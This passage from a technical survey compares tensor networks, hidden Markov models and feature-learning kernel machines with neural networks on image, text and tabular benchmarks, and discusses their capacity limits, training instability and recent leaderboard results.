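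Correlations in a chain with different tensors at each position need not decay exponentially, but the bond dimension still limits how much information can pass along the chain. A hidden state with 120 possible values can carry at most $\log_2120\approx6.9$ bits from one half of a sequence to the other. Suppose the second half of a sequence must repeat the first, and each half is 20 bits long. The state in the middle has to distinguish all $2^{20}$ possible first halves, so the bond dimension must be over a million, and a single matrix there could have about $10^{12}$ entries. Reordering the sequence so that each bit comes right before its copy reduces the bond dimension to 2.

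The order of the inputs can therefore matter as much as the size of the model. No order is ideal for an image. Stoudenmire and Schwab used a zigzag path that keeps neighbouring pixels as close together as possible on average, but any row-by-row path through a 14-by-14 image leaves many vertical neighbours around 14 steps apart.

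## How well do matrix product states and related models perform?

Matrix product states come close to neural networks on simple images and can compete with standard methods on small tabular datasets. They fall far behind neural networks on photographs and ordinary text. Few studies have compared the two kinds of model under equal conditions, so it is less clear how much of that gap is permanent.

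### Images

The traditional first test for an image classifier is MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Stoudenmire and Schwab's 2016 model misclassified fewer than 1% of the test digits. But MNIST is easy, and many methods that do well on it fail on photographs.

Kiwit, Jobst and colleagues (2025), in *Typical Machine Learning Datasets as Low-Depth Quantum Circuits*, tested tensor networks on MNIST and three harder datasets. Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing instead of digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Imagenette has about 13,400 larger photographs, from ten classes that are meant to be easy to tell apart. The team cut each image into up to 16 patches, encoded each patch as a vector, and trained two tensor networks with a bond dimension of 32. One was a matrix product state. The other was a matrix product operator,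 which takes in two copies of the image and can therefore compute quadratic functions of the encoding, not just linear ones.

| Dataset | Best tensor network | Best published neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 98% | over 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | about 89% | 94–98% |
| CIFAR-10 | under 57% | 92–95% |
| Imagenette | 49.5% | about 94% |

A support vector machine, a type of kernel machine, did about as well as the chains on the photographs, scoring 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 50.0% on Imagenette. Guessing would score 10% on each.

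Kiwit and colleagues also gave the encoded CIFAR-10 images to a convolutional neural network, the standard neural design for images, and it reached 90% accuracy. It was still more accurate than the chains when it received compressed images and they received intact ones. So the encoded images contained the information needed to classify them, and the chains did not extract it. However, a bond dimension of 32 is modest, and the team points out that the neural network had the most parameters and a design refined over decades.

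In *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, Nie (2025) writes that matrix product states have "not yet achieved successful application in natural image recognition", and gives two reasons. First, memory limits keep the bond dimension small. Second, the usual feature map lets each pixel enter each term of the function only once, so the model can multiply different pixels' features together but can't multiply a pixel's features by themselves.

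Nie's alternative stacks layers that each compute two linear maps of their input and multiply the results element by element. Each layer can double the polynomial's degree, so the smallest version, with 34 layers, can reach a degree of $2^{34}$, or about 17 billion. Nie reports accuracy similar to that of modern architectures on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) describes newer polynomial networks that match or exceed the ImageNet accuracy of comparable conventional networks at every size tested, and beat earlier polynomial networks by 2 to 3 percentage points.

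These results show that multiplication can replace the usual nonlinearities, even on photographs, but they don't show that an easily contracted tensor network can do the same. Nie's model gains accuracy by giving up the structure that makes trees easy to analyze. Without layer normalization (a step that rescales a layer's values), the model unfolds into a tree, but every leaf is a copy of the same image, so sums over inputs can no longer be computed separately for each branch.

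*(MPO)^2* (2026) applies matrix product operators to image patches, as a convolutional network does with its filters, and finds that different datasets benefit from different tensor-network structures. A larger general-purpose chain may therefore not be the best way to improve on the CIFAR-10 result.

### Small tables of data

Chains have a better chance when there are only a few dozen inputs, since no two inputs are very far apart. In *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús (2024) used a Born machine to look for attacks in computer logs. All three worked at Multiverse Computing, which sells tensor-network software, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome.

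The logs came from a security company and covered 674,704 events over five days, of which 1,007 belonged to real incidents. The team described each event by 23 features and trained the model on the earliest 70% of the harmless events. The model then assigned a probability to each remaining event, and the system flagged those whose probability fell below a threshold. It flagged an average of 83.5% of the incident events, including some from every type of attack, and 1.39% of the harmless ones.

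The paper's stated precision of 92.3%, the share of alarms that were genuine, is inconsistent with its other numbers. A false alarm rate of 1.39% on roughly 202,000 harmless test events gives about 2,800 false alarms, against about 840 genuine ones, so the precision is nearer 23%. That could still be useful, because an analyst would read about 3,650 events instead of 203,000. But the team explored thresholds by counting how many attacks each one caught, which a defender can't do before the attacks happen. Aizpurua and colleagues conclude that their model rivals autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two neural methods for the same job, though it took longer to train than an autoencoder.

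The more recent brain-scan study by Pomarico and colleagues uses a stronger baseline, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and is hard to beat on tables of data. The team had scans from 128 people with schizophrenia, 128 with bipolar disorder and 127 healthy controls. They split the data at random 15 times, each time training on 80% and testing on the rest.

For bipolar disorder, the matrix product state had a median accuracy of 65%, compared with 59% for XGBoost. For schizophrenia, its median accuracy was 67%, compared with 71% for XGBoost. The first difference was statistically significant ($p\approx0.001$), but the second was not ($p\approx0.1$).

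Each test set held only about 51 people, so six percentage points is about three people. The 15 splits reused the same 255 people, so the results are less independent than a simple significance test assumes. The team also scored the matrix product state at its best sweep during training, which probably overstates its performance. A cautious reading is that the two methods performed about equally, and neither did well enough to diagnose anyone. In the schizophrenia task, the matrix product state missed 44% of the patients in the median split.

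### Scaling up hidden Markov models

Text is a much harder test, because the meaning of a word can depend on something said many sentences earlier. Researchers score a language model by the probability $p$ it assigns to the text that actually comes next. On text8, a benchmark made from Wikipedia using only the 26 letters and the space, the usual measure is bits per character, the average of $-\log_2 p$. Guessing evenly among the 27 symbols gives $\log_2 27\approx4.75$ bits. A model that scores 1.57 bits is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing among $2^{1.57}\approx3$ equally likely characters.

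Perplexity is that number of equally likely choices. Researchers usually report it for models that read tokens (words or pieces of words). Lower is better for both measures.

A hidden Markov model with $h$ states multiplies by an $h$-by-$h$ matrix at every step, so doubling the number of states quadruples the work. Zhang and colleagues could train an ordinary (dense) model with up to $2^{15}=32{,}768$ states, whose matrix has about a billion entries. To go further, they replaced it with a Monarch matrix, which mixes the states in two cheaper stages:

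1. Arrange the $h$ numbers in a square grid, and mix the numbers within each column, using a separate small matrix for each column.
2. Mix the numbers within each row in the same way.

Every state can still influence every other. With 100 states, a dense matrix has 10,000 entries, while the ten columns and ten rows of the grid need only 2,000. In general, for $h$ states, the number of entries falls from $h^2$ to about $2h^{3/2}$. This let the team reach $2^{19}=524{,}288$ states. At that size, each character takes about 0.8 billion multiplications, which is fewer than the dense model needed with one-sixteenth as many states.

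The table compares the results with two diffusion models, neural networks that generate text by gradually removing noise. LM1B is a collection of about a billion words, split here into tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192.

| Model | text8 (bits per character) | LM1B (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense hidden Markov model | 1.69 | 321 |
| Monarch hidden Markov model | 1.57 | 190 |
| D3PM (diffusion, 2021) | at most 1.61 | at most 138 |
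| SEDD (diffusion, 2024) | at most 1.47 | at most 40 |

The diffusion scores are upper limits because those models can't calculate the probability of a text exactly, whereas a hidden Markov model can.

On text8 the Monarch model beats one neural model and comes fairly close to the other, SEDD, trailing it by a tenth of a bit per character. Over a passage of 256 characters, that difference means SEDD typically gives the real text about 50 million times as much probability as the Monarch model does. On LM1B the gap is large, with SEDD's perplexity less than a quarter of the Monarch model's.

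Zhang and colleagues took the diffusion scores from other papers and did not match the models for compute. They give no score for an ordinary transformer that predicts the next token. A transformer's perplexity from another paper would be comparable only if that model split text into the same tokens, because perplexity depends on how much text each token covers.

The study's scaling curves compare hidden Markov models only with each other. At every compute budget tested, the Monarch models scored better than the dense ones. A version with three mixing stages scored 2.14, 2.01, 1.90 and 1.81 bits per character as the number of states doubled from $2^{12}$ to $2^{15}$. The improvement shrank slightly with each doubling, from 0.13 to 0.11 to 0.09.

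Memory was the next obstacle. With $2^{18}$ states and a batch of 128 passages, training the dense model would take 288 GB, and the two-stage Monarch model takes 65 GB. Nearly all of the 65 GB holds intermediate results, not parameters, because training has to store the value of every state at every position in the text. Extra mixing stages reduce compute but add more values to store, so the three-stage and four-stage versions need 96 and 128 GB. Storing fewer values might help, since the team found that it could drop up to 90% of the states at each step without much loss of accuracy.

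The same method did less well on images, where the task was to assign probabilities to pictures rather than classify them. The score is bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to record one colour value, so lower is better. An uncompressed value takes 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues used a tree-shaped probabilistic circuit with Monarch matrices in place of dense ones. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, it scored 4.62, compared with 5.08 for an earlier circuit, 4.28 for RealNVP, a neural model from 2017, and 3.72 for a diffusion model from 2021. At 64 by 64 pixels, the circuit scored 4.33, RealNVP 3.98 and the diffusion model 3.40.

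The team acknowledges that its image models lag behind neural ones. It suggests that there may be no architecture for images as simple and uniform, and therefore as easy to enlarge, as the hidden Markov model. The circuit also treated each 8-by-8 patch as a separate picture, so it could not learn, for example, that a patch of sky usually has more sky beside it.

### Tensor networks as language models

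The most recent test of tensor networks on text was discouraging, although matrix product states might be expected to do better than hidden Markov models because, when they allow negative entries, they can represent some distributions far more compactly. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) took three tensor-network designs from earlier papers and trained them on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a language model. Two were Born machines, one a matrix product state and the other a tree, and the third was a chain with a conventional neural output step. These baselines seem to be the only recent language models built entirely or almost entirely from tensor networks, apart from transformers rebuilt with polynomial layers.

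The team compared them with its own model, the tree-gram. A tree-gram merges neighbouring tokens by multiplication, level by level, but it also contains ordinary neural layers and normalization, so it is not a tensor network. With the same number of parameters, it beat all three designs at every context length. The best tensor network trailed it by 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) when the models were given two previous tokens. The gap grew to 0.95 nats with 31 previous tokens, so the tensor network's perplexity was about 2.6 times as high.

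Tree-grams performed about as well as deep transformers with contexts of up to about seven previous tokens, but worse with longer ones. Das and colleagues matched the models' number of parameters, context length and number of training steps, but not their compute. A tree-gram builds a new tree for every position in the text, which is a main bottleneck in scaling it to longer contexts. Transformers also generated text roughly 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

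No study appears to have compared matrix product states or hidden Markov models with transformers trained on the same text at several matched compute budgets, so it is unclear whether the performance gap widens or narrows as the models grow.

### Why the gaps exist

Much of the gap on text for hidden Markov models probably comes from the model class itself. The largest Monarch model, with $2^{19}$ states, can carry only 19 bits forward. Identifying two arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192 takes 26 bits, so the model can't always remember even the last two tokens exactly. A transformer can look back at every earlier token within its context. Adding states helps only slowly. Multiplying their number by 16 added four bits, and doubling the capacity to 38 bits would require about 275 billion states.

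This argument is not conclusive for other tensor networks, and there is good evidence that training limits some of them. The tree in the TinyStories experiment did best with only two previous tokens. With seven or more, it did little better than a model that uses only token frequencies. Extra context shouldn't make a model worse, because the model could learn to ignore it. The tree's bonds had to be narrower at longer contexts to keep the parameter count matched, but this seems unlikely to explain why it did so badly.

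A likely cause is that long products are numerically unstable. Multiplying 32 numbers of size 0.5 gives about $2\times10^{-10}$, and multiplying 32 numbers of size 1.5 gives about 430,000. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the error. If the output is vanishingly small, so are the gradients. When Das and colleagues removed the neural layers, normalization and shortcut connections from a tree-gram, the typical gradient at the start of training fell from about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-12}$ or less. They did not train that version at full scale. Kiwit and colleagues noticed the same numerical instability in their image classifiers.

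Better starting values can improve performance. Kiwit and colleagues built their initial chains by adding up 1,000 encoded training images and compressing the sum, which worked better on Imagenette than random starting values for both kinds of chain. Zhang and colleagues trained several small hidden Markov models and multiplied them together to initialise a large one. With $2^{15}$ states, this improved the score from 1.88 to 1.81 bits per character without changing the model's size or form. Tang and colleagues' ring experiment is consistent with these results.

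Spectral learning has a theoretical guarantee, but it has not yet solved the problem. On TinyStories, it did worse than counting how often each sequence of three tokens occurs. The most effective remedies may also make the model harder to analyze exactly. Normalization stabilises training, but it divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so the model is no longer a polynomial and some exact calculations stop working.

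The remaining explanation is that too few people have worked on these models. Hamreras, Singh and Orús (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability of neural networks*, argue that tensor methods deserve much more attention. All three are affiliated with Multiverse Computing, and they study neural networks whose weight matrices have been replaced by tensor networks, not matrix product states used alone. Still, thousands of researchers have tuned convolutional networks and transformers, while the tensor networks in these comparisons are often baselines in papers about other models, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own model.

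The Monarch project alone cut the perplexity of hidden Markov models on LM1B by about 40%, mainly through a better choice of matrix. Similar work could plausibly improve image classifiers, whose bond dimensions are still small and whose training is unreliable. Improving results on long texts would probably require a different structure, because a larger chain of the same kind gains so few bits of memory.

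## How do kernel machines learn, and how well do they perform?

A kernel machine learns by solving one system of linear equations, with an unknown weight for each training example. Unlike a matrix product state, it compares whole inputs with each other, so information doesn't have to travel along a chain, and its training can't get stuck on a poor solution. But it has two long-standing weaknesses: the computation grows steeply with the number of examples, and the similarity score is the same for every task. Since 2024 researchers have made most progress on the second, by building machines that adjust the score to the task. On tabular data these machines perform about as well as the standard tree-based methods, though a new kind of neural network has recently outperformed both.

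### Kernel ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a linear function, and a kernel lets it do so in a much larger set of features. A feature map $\phi$ turns an input $x$ into a longer list of numbers, and the model is $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. With two inputs, the map $\phi(x)=(x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2)$ lets a linear model represent quadratic curves. For a 784-pixel image the same kind of map has 307,720 features, but nobody has to compute them, because their inner product has a shortcut:

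$$\phi(x)\cdot\phi(z)=(x\cdot z)^2$$

The right-hand side takes 784 multiplications and one squaring. This inner product is the kernel $k(x,z)$. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, but computing it takes little more than a distance and one exponential.

Training looks for the $w$ that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-w\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

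The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the ridge penalty. The length $\lVert w\rVert$ of the best $w$ is the RKHS norm of $f$. The RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the set of functions that can be built from the kernel. A large norm means a large or rough function.

With infinitely many features, $w$ has infinitely many entries, but the representer theorem shows that the best $w$ needs only one coefficient per training example. Any $w$ is the sum of a combination of the training examples' feature vectors and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. The remainder doesn't affect $f(x_i)$ at any training example, so it can't improve the fit, but it increases the penalty. The best $w$ therefore has no remainder, and $w=\sum_i\alpha_i\phi(x_i)$. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) reaches the same form through gradient descent, which, starting from $w=0$, only adds multiples of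 the training feature vectors. Substituting this $w$ gives the kernel machine $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x,x_i)$, a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

Only $n$ unknown weights remain. If $K$ is the $n$-by-$n$ table of similarities between training examples, the quantity to minimise becomes $\lVert y-K\alpha\rVert^2+\lambda\,\alpha^{\top}K\alpha$. Setting its gradient to zero gives

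$$\alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$$

This solution doesn't depend on random starting values or a learning rate, so two people with the same data and settings get the same machine. They still have to choose the kernel, its width and $\lambda$, usually by trying many combinations on held-out data.

### A machine with two training examples

Take the kernel $k(x,z)=e^{-|x-z|^2/2}$, a point at 0 with label +1 and a point at 2 with label −1, and no ridge penalty. The similarity between the two points is $e^{-2}\approx0.135$, so the equations are

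$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.135\\0.135&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1\\\alpha_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

By symmetry $\alpha_2=-\alpha_1$, and the first row then gives $\alpha_1=1/(1-0.135)\approx1.157$. The weights are slightly larger than 1 in magnitude to offset the pull towards zero that each point exerts on the output at the other. At 0.5 the output is $1.157\times(0.882-0.325)\approx0.645$. The output is zero at 1, halfway between the points, and approaches zero far from both, where the training data contain no information.

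*Interpretable Kernels* (Groenen and Greenacre, 2025) derives a formula for the penalty in terms of the predictions alone. For a machine that fits its labels exactly, the squared RKHS norm is $y^{\top}K^{-1}y=y^{\top}\alpha$. In this example it is $1.157+1.157\approx2.313$, so the norm is about 1.52.

If the second point moved from 2 to 0.5, the function would have to fall from +1 to −1 within a quarter of the distance, so the weights would grow to about ±8.5 and the norm to about 4.1. With the original points, a ridge penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ shrinks the weights to ±1.037 and the norm to 1.36, but it also lowers the output at 0 from 1 to about 0.90. The norm matters for safety because it limits how fast the output can change, and certificates are based on this limit.

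### The cost of more examples

The table $K$ has $n^2$ entries, and solving the equations directly takes on the order of $n^3$ steps. Doubling the data quadruples the memory and multiplies the time by eight. With 70,000 examples, the table has 4.9 billion entries, or about 39 GB at eight bytes each. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for direct solution on an ordinary graphics processor at roughly this size. Each prediction also requires comparing the new input with every stored example.

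Several methods raise this limit. The Nyström approximation gives weights to only a few thousand examples, called centres. EigenPro keeps all the examples but finds the weights by gradient descent, rescaled to converge quickly. Falkon (2017) combines a set of centres with a fast iterative solver. In 2020, Giacomo Meanti and colleagues used a later version of Falkon to train on about a billion taxi trips. A 2023 version of EigenPro lets the number of centres grow independently of the amount of data, as the size of a neural network can.

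These methods all still produce a weighted sum of similarities, whose norm we can calculate from the weights. So scale is no longer the main obstacle to using kernel machines, though even a billion examples don't help much if the kernel measures the wrong kind of similarity.

### What a fixed kernel can't learn

An ordinary kernel treats all input variables alike. If only three of 200 measurements matter for a diagnosis, a Gaussian kernel still counts two patients as dissimilar when they differ in the other 197.

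Theorists have worked out what this costs when the data are spread uniformly. With $d$ inputs and somewhat more than $d^p$ examples, but far fewer than $d^{p+1}$, kernel ridge regression learns the part of the target function that is a polynomial of degree $p$ and essentially nothing beyond it. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, illustrate this with 200 inputs, each −1 or 1, and the target

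$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_1x_2x_3$$

A few hundred examples are enough to start learning the first three terms, but the last term has degree 3 and takes on the order of $200^3$, or 8 million, examples to learn. A kernel machine that learns all but the last term misses a quarter of the target's variance. In the experiments, the error was still large with $d^2=40{,}000$ examples. Neural networks did about as well as the kernel when data were scarce and much better once there were a few thousand examples. Real images and medical records are far from uniformly distributed, which usually makes them easier to learn, so the rule is a general guide and doesn't predict the error on any one dataset.

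The same limit applies to some neural networks. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that if a network is wide enough and starts from suitably scaled random weights, each weight barely moves during training. The network then behaves like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how similarly the network's outputs on two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The result revived interest in kernels because it let theorists prove results about very wide networks. But networks of practical size often outperform their own tangent kernels, so they must gain something from changing their features during training. Researchers began to ask whether kernel machines could also change their features during training.

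### Recursive feature machines

The recursive feature machine, which Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2024, learns its kernel from its own predictions. It measures the distance between two inputs as $\sqrt{(x-z)^{\top}M(x-z)}$, where the matrix $M$ says how much each direction counts. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with $M$ as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance.
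2. Fit kernel ridge regression with the current $M$.
3. At every training example, compute the gradient of the fitted function, the list of its slopes with respect to each input. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the results. This gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

$$\text{AGOP}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}$$

4. Replace $M$ with the AGOP, or with a power of it such as its square root.
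5. Repeat from step 2, usually for no more than ten rounds, and keep the round that does best on held-out data.

The earlier toy function $x_1+2x_1x_2$ shows what the matrix records. Its gradient is $(1+2x_2,\ 2x_1)$, which equals (1,0), (3,0), (1,2) and (3,2) at the four possible inputs. Averaging the outer products gives

$$\text{AGOP}=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal shows that the function is more sensitive to $x_1$ than to $x_2$. The eigenvectors are (2,1), with eigenvalue 6, and (1,−2), with eigenvalue 1. With this matrix as $M$, a step along (2,1) counts as $\sqrt6\approx2.4$ times as far as an equally long step along (1,−2). A third input that did not affect the function would have a row and a column of zeros, so it would have no effect in the next round.

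After training, $M$ is fixed and the model is an ordinary kernel machine applied to linearly transformed inputs, so its RKHS norm is as easy to compute as before. Feature learning thus preserves the kernel machine's structure, whereas the normalization that helps tensor networks train can prevent exact calculations.

The idea came from Radhakrishnan and colleagues' observation that in trained neural networks, the matrix $W^{\top}W$ formed from a layer's weights $W$ closely resembles a power of the AGOP. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) derived a related formula that must hold once a network trained with a penalty on its weights has converged. They also constructed cases in which the resemblance to a power of the AGOP almost disappears. A recursive feature machine therefore isn't a faithful copy of a neural network, even where the two learn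 similar features.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also compared the methods on 120 small tabular datasets. Average accuracy was 85.10% for the recursive feature machine, 85.22% for a version with the new formula, and 83.71% for a plain Laplace kernel, which is like the Gaussian but has a sharper peak. Learning the kernel therefore raised accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points on average. The gain should be much larger where only a few inputs or directions matter.

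### What theorists have proved

Zhu and colleagues explain why the first round can be useful even when its predictions are poor. In the example with 200 inputs, the first fit misses the product $x_1x_2x_3$ but learns that the output rises with $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, which are the only inputs in the missing term. Zhu and colleagues proved that the average squared slopes of the fitted function identify the inputs that matter to the part it has learned. Reweighting the inputs by these averages effectively reduces the problem from 200 inputs to three, so the second fit can learn the whole function.

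Some functions need more rounds. Consider

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$$

The first round finds $x_1$ and $x_2$. With those two amplified, the third term becomes easy to detect because it adds only one new input, and then so does the fourth. The leap complexity of a function is the largest number of new inputs that must be learned in a single step when the terms are learned in the best possible order. It is 1 for this function and 3 for the product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, which has no simpler terms that would reveal any of the inputs first.

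The main theorem is that somewhat more than $d^{L-1/2}$ examples per round are enough, where $L$ is the leap complexity. The degree of the polynomial no longer determines how many examples are needed. For the four-term function, a fixed kernel would need on the order of $d^4$ examples, or 62.5 billion with 500 inputs. In an experiment with 500 inputs and a sample size of about 270, the reweighted machine identified all four relevant inputs.

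When $L=1$, the kernel method needs fewer examples than earlier theory gives for two-layer neural networks, by a factor of $\sqrt d$. When $L$ is larger, it needs more, by about the same factor. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, it usually beat neural networks and otherwise matched them, but the functions being learned were of the kind that suits it.

The theorem covers a simplified recursive feature machine. It reweights only single inputs, not combinations of them, and draws new examples in every round, whereas the standard method reuses the same ones. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed. In 2025, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy studied another special case, linear models, and proved that recursive feature machines can recover a low-rank matrix from limited measurements. Neither result guarantees that the standard method will find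 the right features in real data, such as a hospital's.

### Modular arithmetic and symmetric data

Modular arithmetic is a popular test of feature learning because the inputs as given contain no hint of the answer. Numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so with 61 numbers, 60 + 2 = 1. Each number is given to the model as a list of 61 digits, all zero except for a single 1, so the input doesn't show that 7 comes after 6. Neural networks trained on such tasks often "grok": they fit the training examples early, do no better than guessing on new ones for a long time, and then improve to nearly perfect accuracy.

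Mallinar and colleagues found in 2024 that recursive feature machines also show grokking, so it doesn't require a neural network or gradient descent. When the machines train on half of the 3,721 possible sums, they eventually get the other half right. The matrix $M$ develops blocks in which each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place, which matches the wrap-around structure of the task.

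A small change to the training set can prevent kernel machines from generalizing. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained machines on every sum except the 61 doubles, such as 5 + 5. This left a symmetric training set, which contained $(b,a)$ for every pair $(a,b)$. The machines were trained on 98% of all sums but got none of the doubles right. When the researchers moved one randomly chosen example from the training set to the test set, accuracy with a Gaussian kernel rose from 0% to 98%. With a quadratic kernel, it took 200 removals to reach 91%. Removing examples in mirror-image pairs, which keeps the symmetry, didn't help.

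This exact failure is probably uncommon in practice, because real datasets are rarely so symmetric and a single deletion was enough to repair the Gaussian machine. It still shows that testing can miss a failure, since a team that tested only on randomly chosen sums would have measured perfect accuracy. The closed-form solution at every step did not reveal the problem either.

### Noisy labels

Pasternak, in a master's thesis at the University of California San Diego, replaced between 2% and 32% of the training labels in the modular tasks with wrong ones. Neural networks kept a test accuracy above 80%. The accuracy of recursive feature machines fell quickly, and with 32% of the labels wrong it was 68 percentage points below that of the networks. Recursive feature machines also did worse when some examples were repeated in the training set and others were missing.

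To find the cause, Pasternak took the features from the first layer of a neural network trained with 16% noise and gave them to an ordinary Laplace kernel machine. This machine was nearly perfect at every noise level, better than the network. So kernel regression could handle the wrong labels, and the problem was the features selected by the AGOP. A plausible explanation is that a machine that fits wrong labels exactly has steep slopes around them, and the AGOP gives more weight to steep slopes.

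Pasternak's remedy transforms the labels before each fit, averages the AGOP over several rounds and uses a stronger ridge penalty. Under label noise, it closed an average of 64% of the gap to neural networks. The standard machine's penalty was a thousand times weaker, and a stronger penalty alone should reduce overfitting, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the other two changes. Medical labels are often wrong, so anyone who trains such a machine for diagnosis should check how its features change with the penalty.

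### Splitting the data with a tree

A single matrix $M$ applies to all the data, which is a drawback if different inputs matter for different groups. Beaglehole and colleagues address this, and the cost of large datasets, with a method called xRFM. It works in two stages:

1. Fit a recursive feature machine for one round on a random sample. Take the top eigenvector of its AGOP, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive, and split the data at the median along that direction. Split each half in the same way until no group has more than about 60,000 examples.
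2. Train a separate recursive feature machine on each group, or "leaf".

A new input follows the splits to one leaf, and only that leaf's machine makes the prediction. With $n$ examples, training time grows as $n\log n$ and prediction time as $\log n$. In one test the target depended on three inputs if $x_0$ was positive and on three others if it was negative. xRFM split on $x_0$ first and then identified the right three inputs on each side, while a single recursive feature machine could only identify all seven as relevant.

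The leaf machines also improve on the original design by choosing from a wider family of kernels, including some that treat each column of a table separately. They can also use just the diagonal of the AGOP, which reweights single columns without mixing them. This suits tables, where a column such as age or blood pressure usually has its own meaning.

Users can inspect the AGOP of each leaf. On a dataset of California house prices, the most important input was longitude, which is plausible because the coast lies to the west. On breast cancer biopsy data, it was the average number of concave points on the cell nuclei, a known sign of malignancy. These matrices describe what the model responds to across a group of examples, but they don't explain individual predictions or show whether an input causes the outcome.

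Beaglehole and colleagues tested xRFM against 31 other methods on TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular datasets. It came first on the 100 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, with an average rank of 4.7. TabPFN-v2, a neural network, had an average rank of 6.6, and CatBoost, a leading tree-based method, 7.8. xRFM's typical error on these datasets was 17% lower than that of ordinary kernel ridge regression. It came third on the 200 classification datasets.

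In the regression comparison, TabPFN-v2 was at a disadvantage on larger datasets because memory limits capped its training at 10,000 examples per dataset. The first-place regression result seems to come from the improved leaf machines rather than the tree, since the seven TALENT datasets listed as large enough to need a split are all classification tasks.

The team tested the tree on 17 datasets with 70,000 to 500,000 examples. Compared with published results for tree-based methods and neural networks, xRFM again came first in regression and was second in classification. Training took about two hours per regression dataset on average. On TabArena-Lite, a reduced version of another benchmark with 51 datasets, xRFM was among the top three in regression, and no other method was both more accurate and faster at making predictions. In classification, it was competitive but not among the leaders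 on every measure.

### Tabular leaderboards in late 2026

These rankings are now out of date, mainly because of tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained on a huge number of tables, most of them synthetic. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows as context and predicts the missing labels without further training. TabPFN-v2 was an early example. Its successor, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), has 220 million parameters and can read a million rows. It ranks first of 37 methods on TALENT, according to the company, which sells access to the model.

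*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full TabArena leaderboard as of October 2026, with 99 entries. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with a default random forest (an average of many decision trees) fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The last column gives the gap between a method's error and the best method's error on each dataset, averaged across datasets.

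| Method | Type | Elo, all datasets | Elo, regression | Gap to best, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 2,395 | 0.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 | 2,144 | 2.8% |
| LightGBM | decision trees | 1,411 | 1,515 | 10.6% |
| XGBoost | decision trees | 1,359 | 1,444 | 11.1% |
| xRFM | kernel machine | 1,336 | 1,495 | 9.7% |
| Random forest | decision trees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17.8% |

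The figures for LightGBM, XGBoost and xRFM are for tuned versions that combine several models. xRFM ranks 41st overall and 32nd in regression. Its rating implies that it would lose to Kumo-Tabular on about 97% of datasets and to LightGBM on about 61%. Tuning matters a great deal for xRFM, which rates only slightly above the random forest with default settings. The foundation models reach their ratings without tuning.

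xRFM ranked first on TALENT but lower on TabArena, and new competitors only partly explain the drop. Beaglehole and colleagues checked the datasets that the two benchmarks share and found that xRFM still came first in regression on those datasets under TALENT's procedure. They suggest that TabArena's stronger baselines, different tuning and use of cross-validation may account for the difference. The TALENT result is therefore evidence that kernel machines can match well-tuned trees, but not that they reliably beat them.

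An average rank can also hide a method's strengths. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) argues that the usual rankings identify reliable default models well but undervalue models that perform best on particular datasets. Kernel machines, for instance, still do well on smooth functions with few examples. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) compares TabPFN with Gaussian processes, whose mean prediction follows the same formula as kernel ridge regression. On 29 test functions with 100 inputs and 1,000 training examples, the Gaussian process had significantly lower error on 14 and higher error on 12.

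Most TabArena datasets also come from a single stable source, so their scores overstate how well a model will do on data from new hospitals or later years. BeyondArena, a benchmark with 142 datasets, includes such shifts. In Prior Labs' tests, tuned conventional neural networks still did best on data from unseen groups or later periods and on the largest tables. xRFM isn't among the 41 methods on the BeyondArena leaderboard, so it isn't known how it would compare there.

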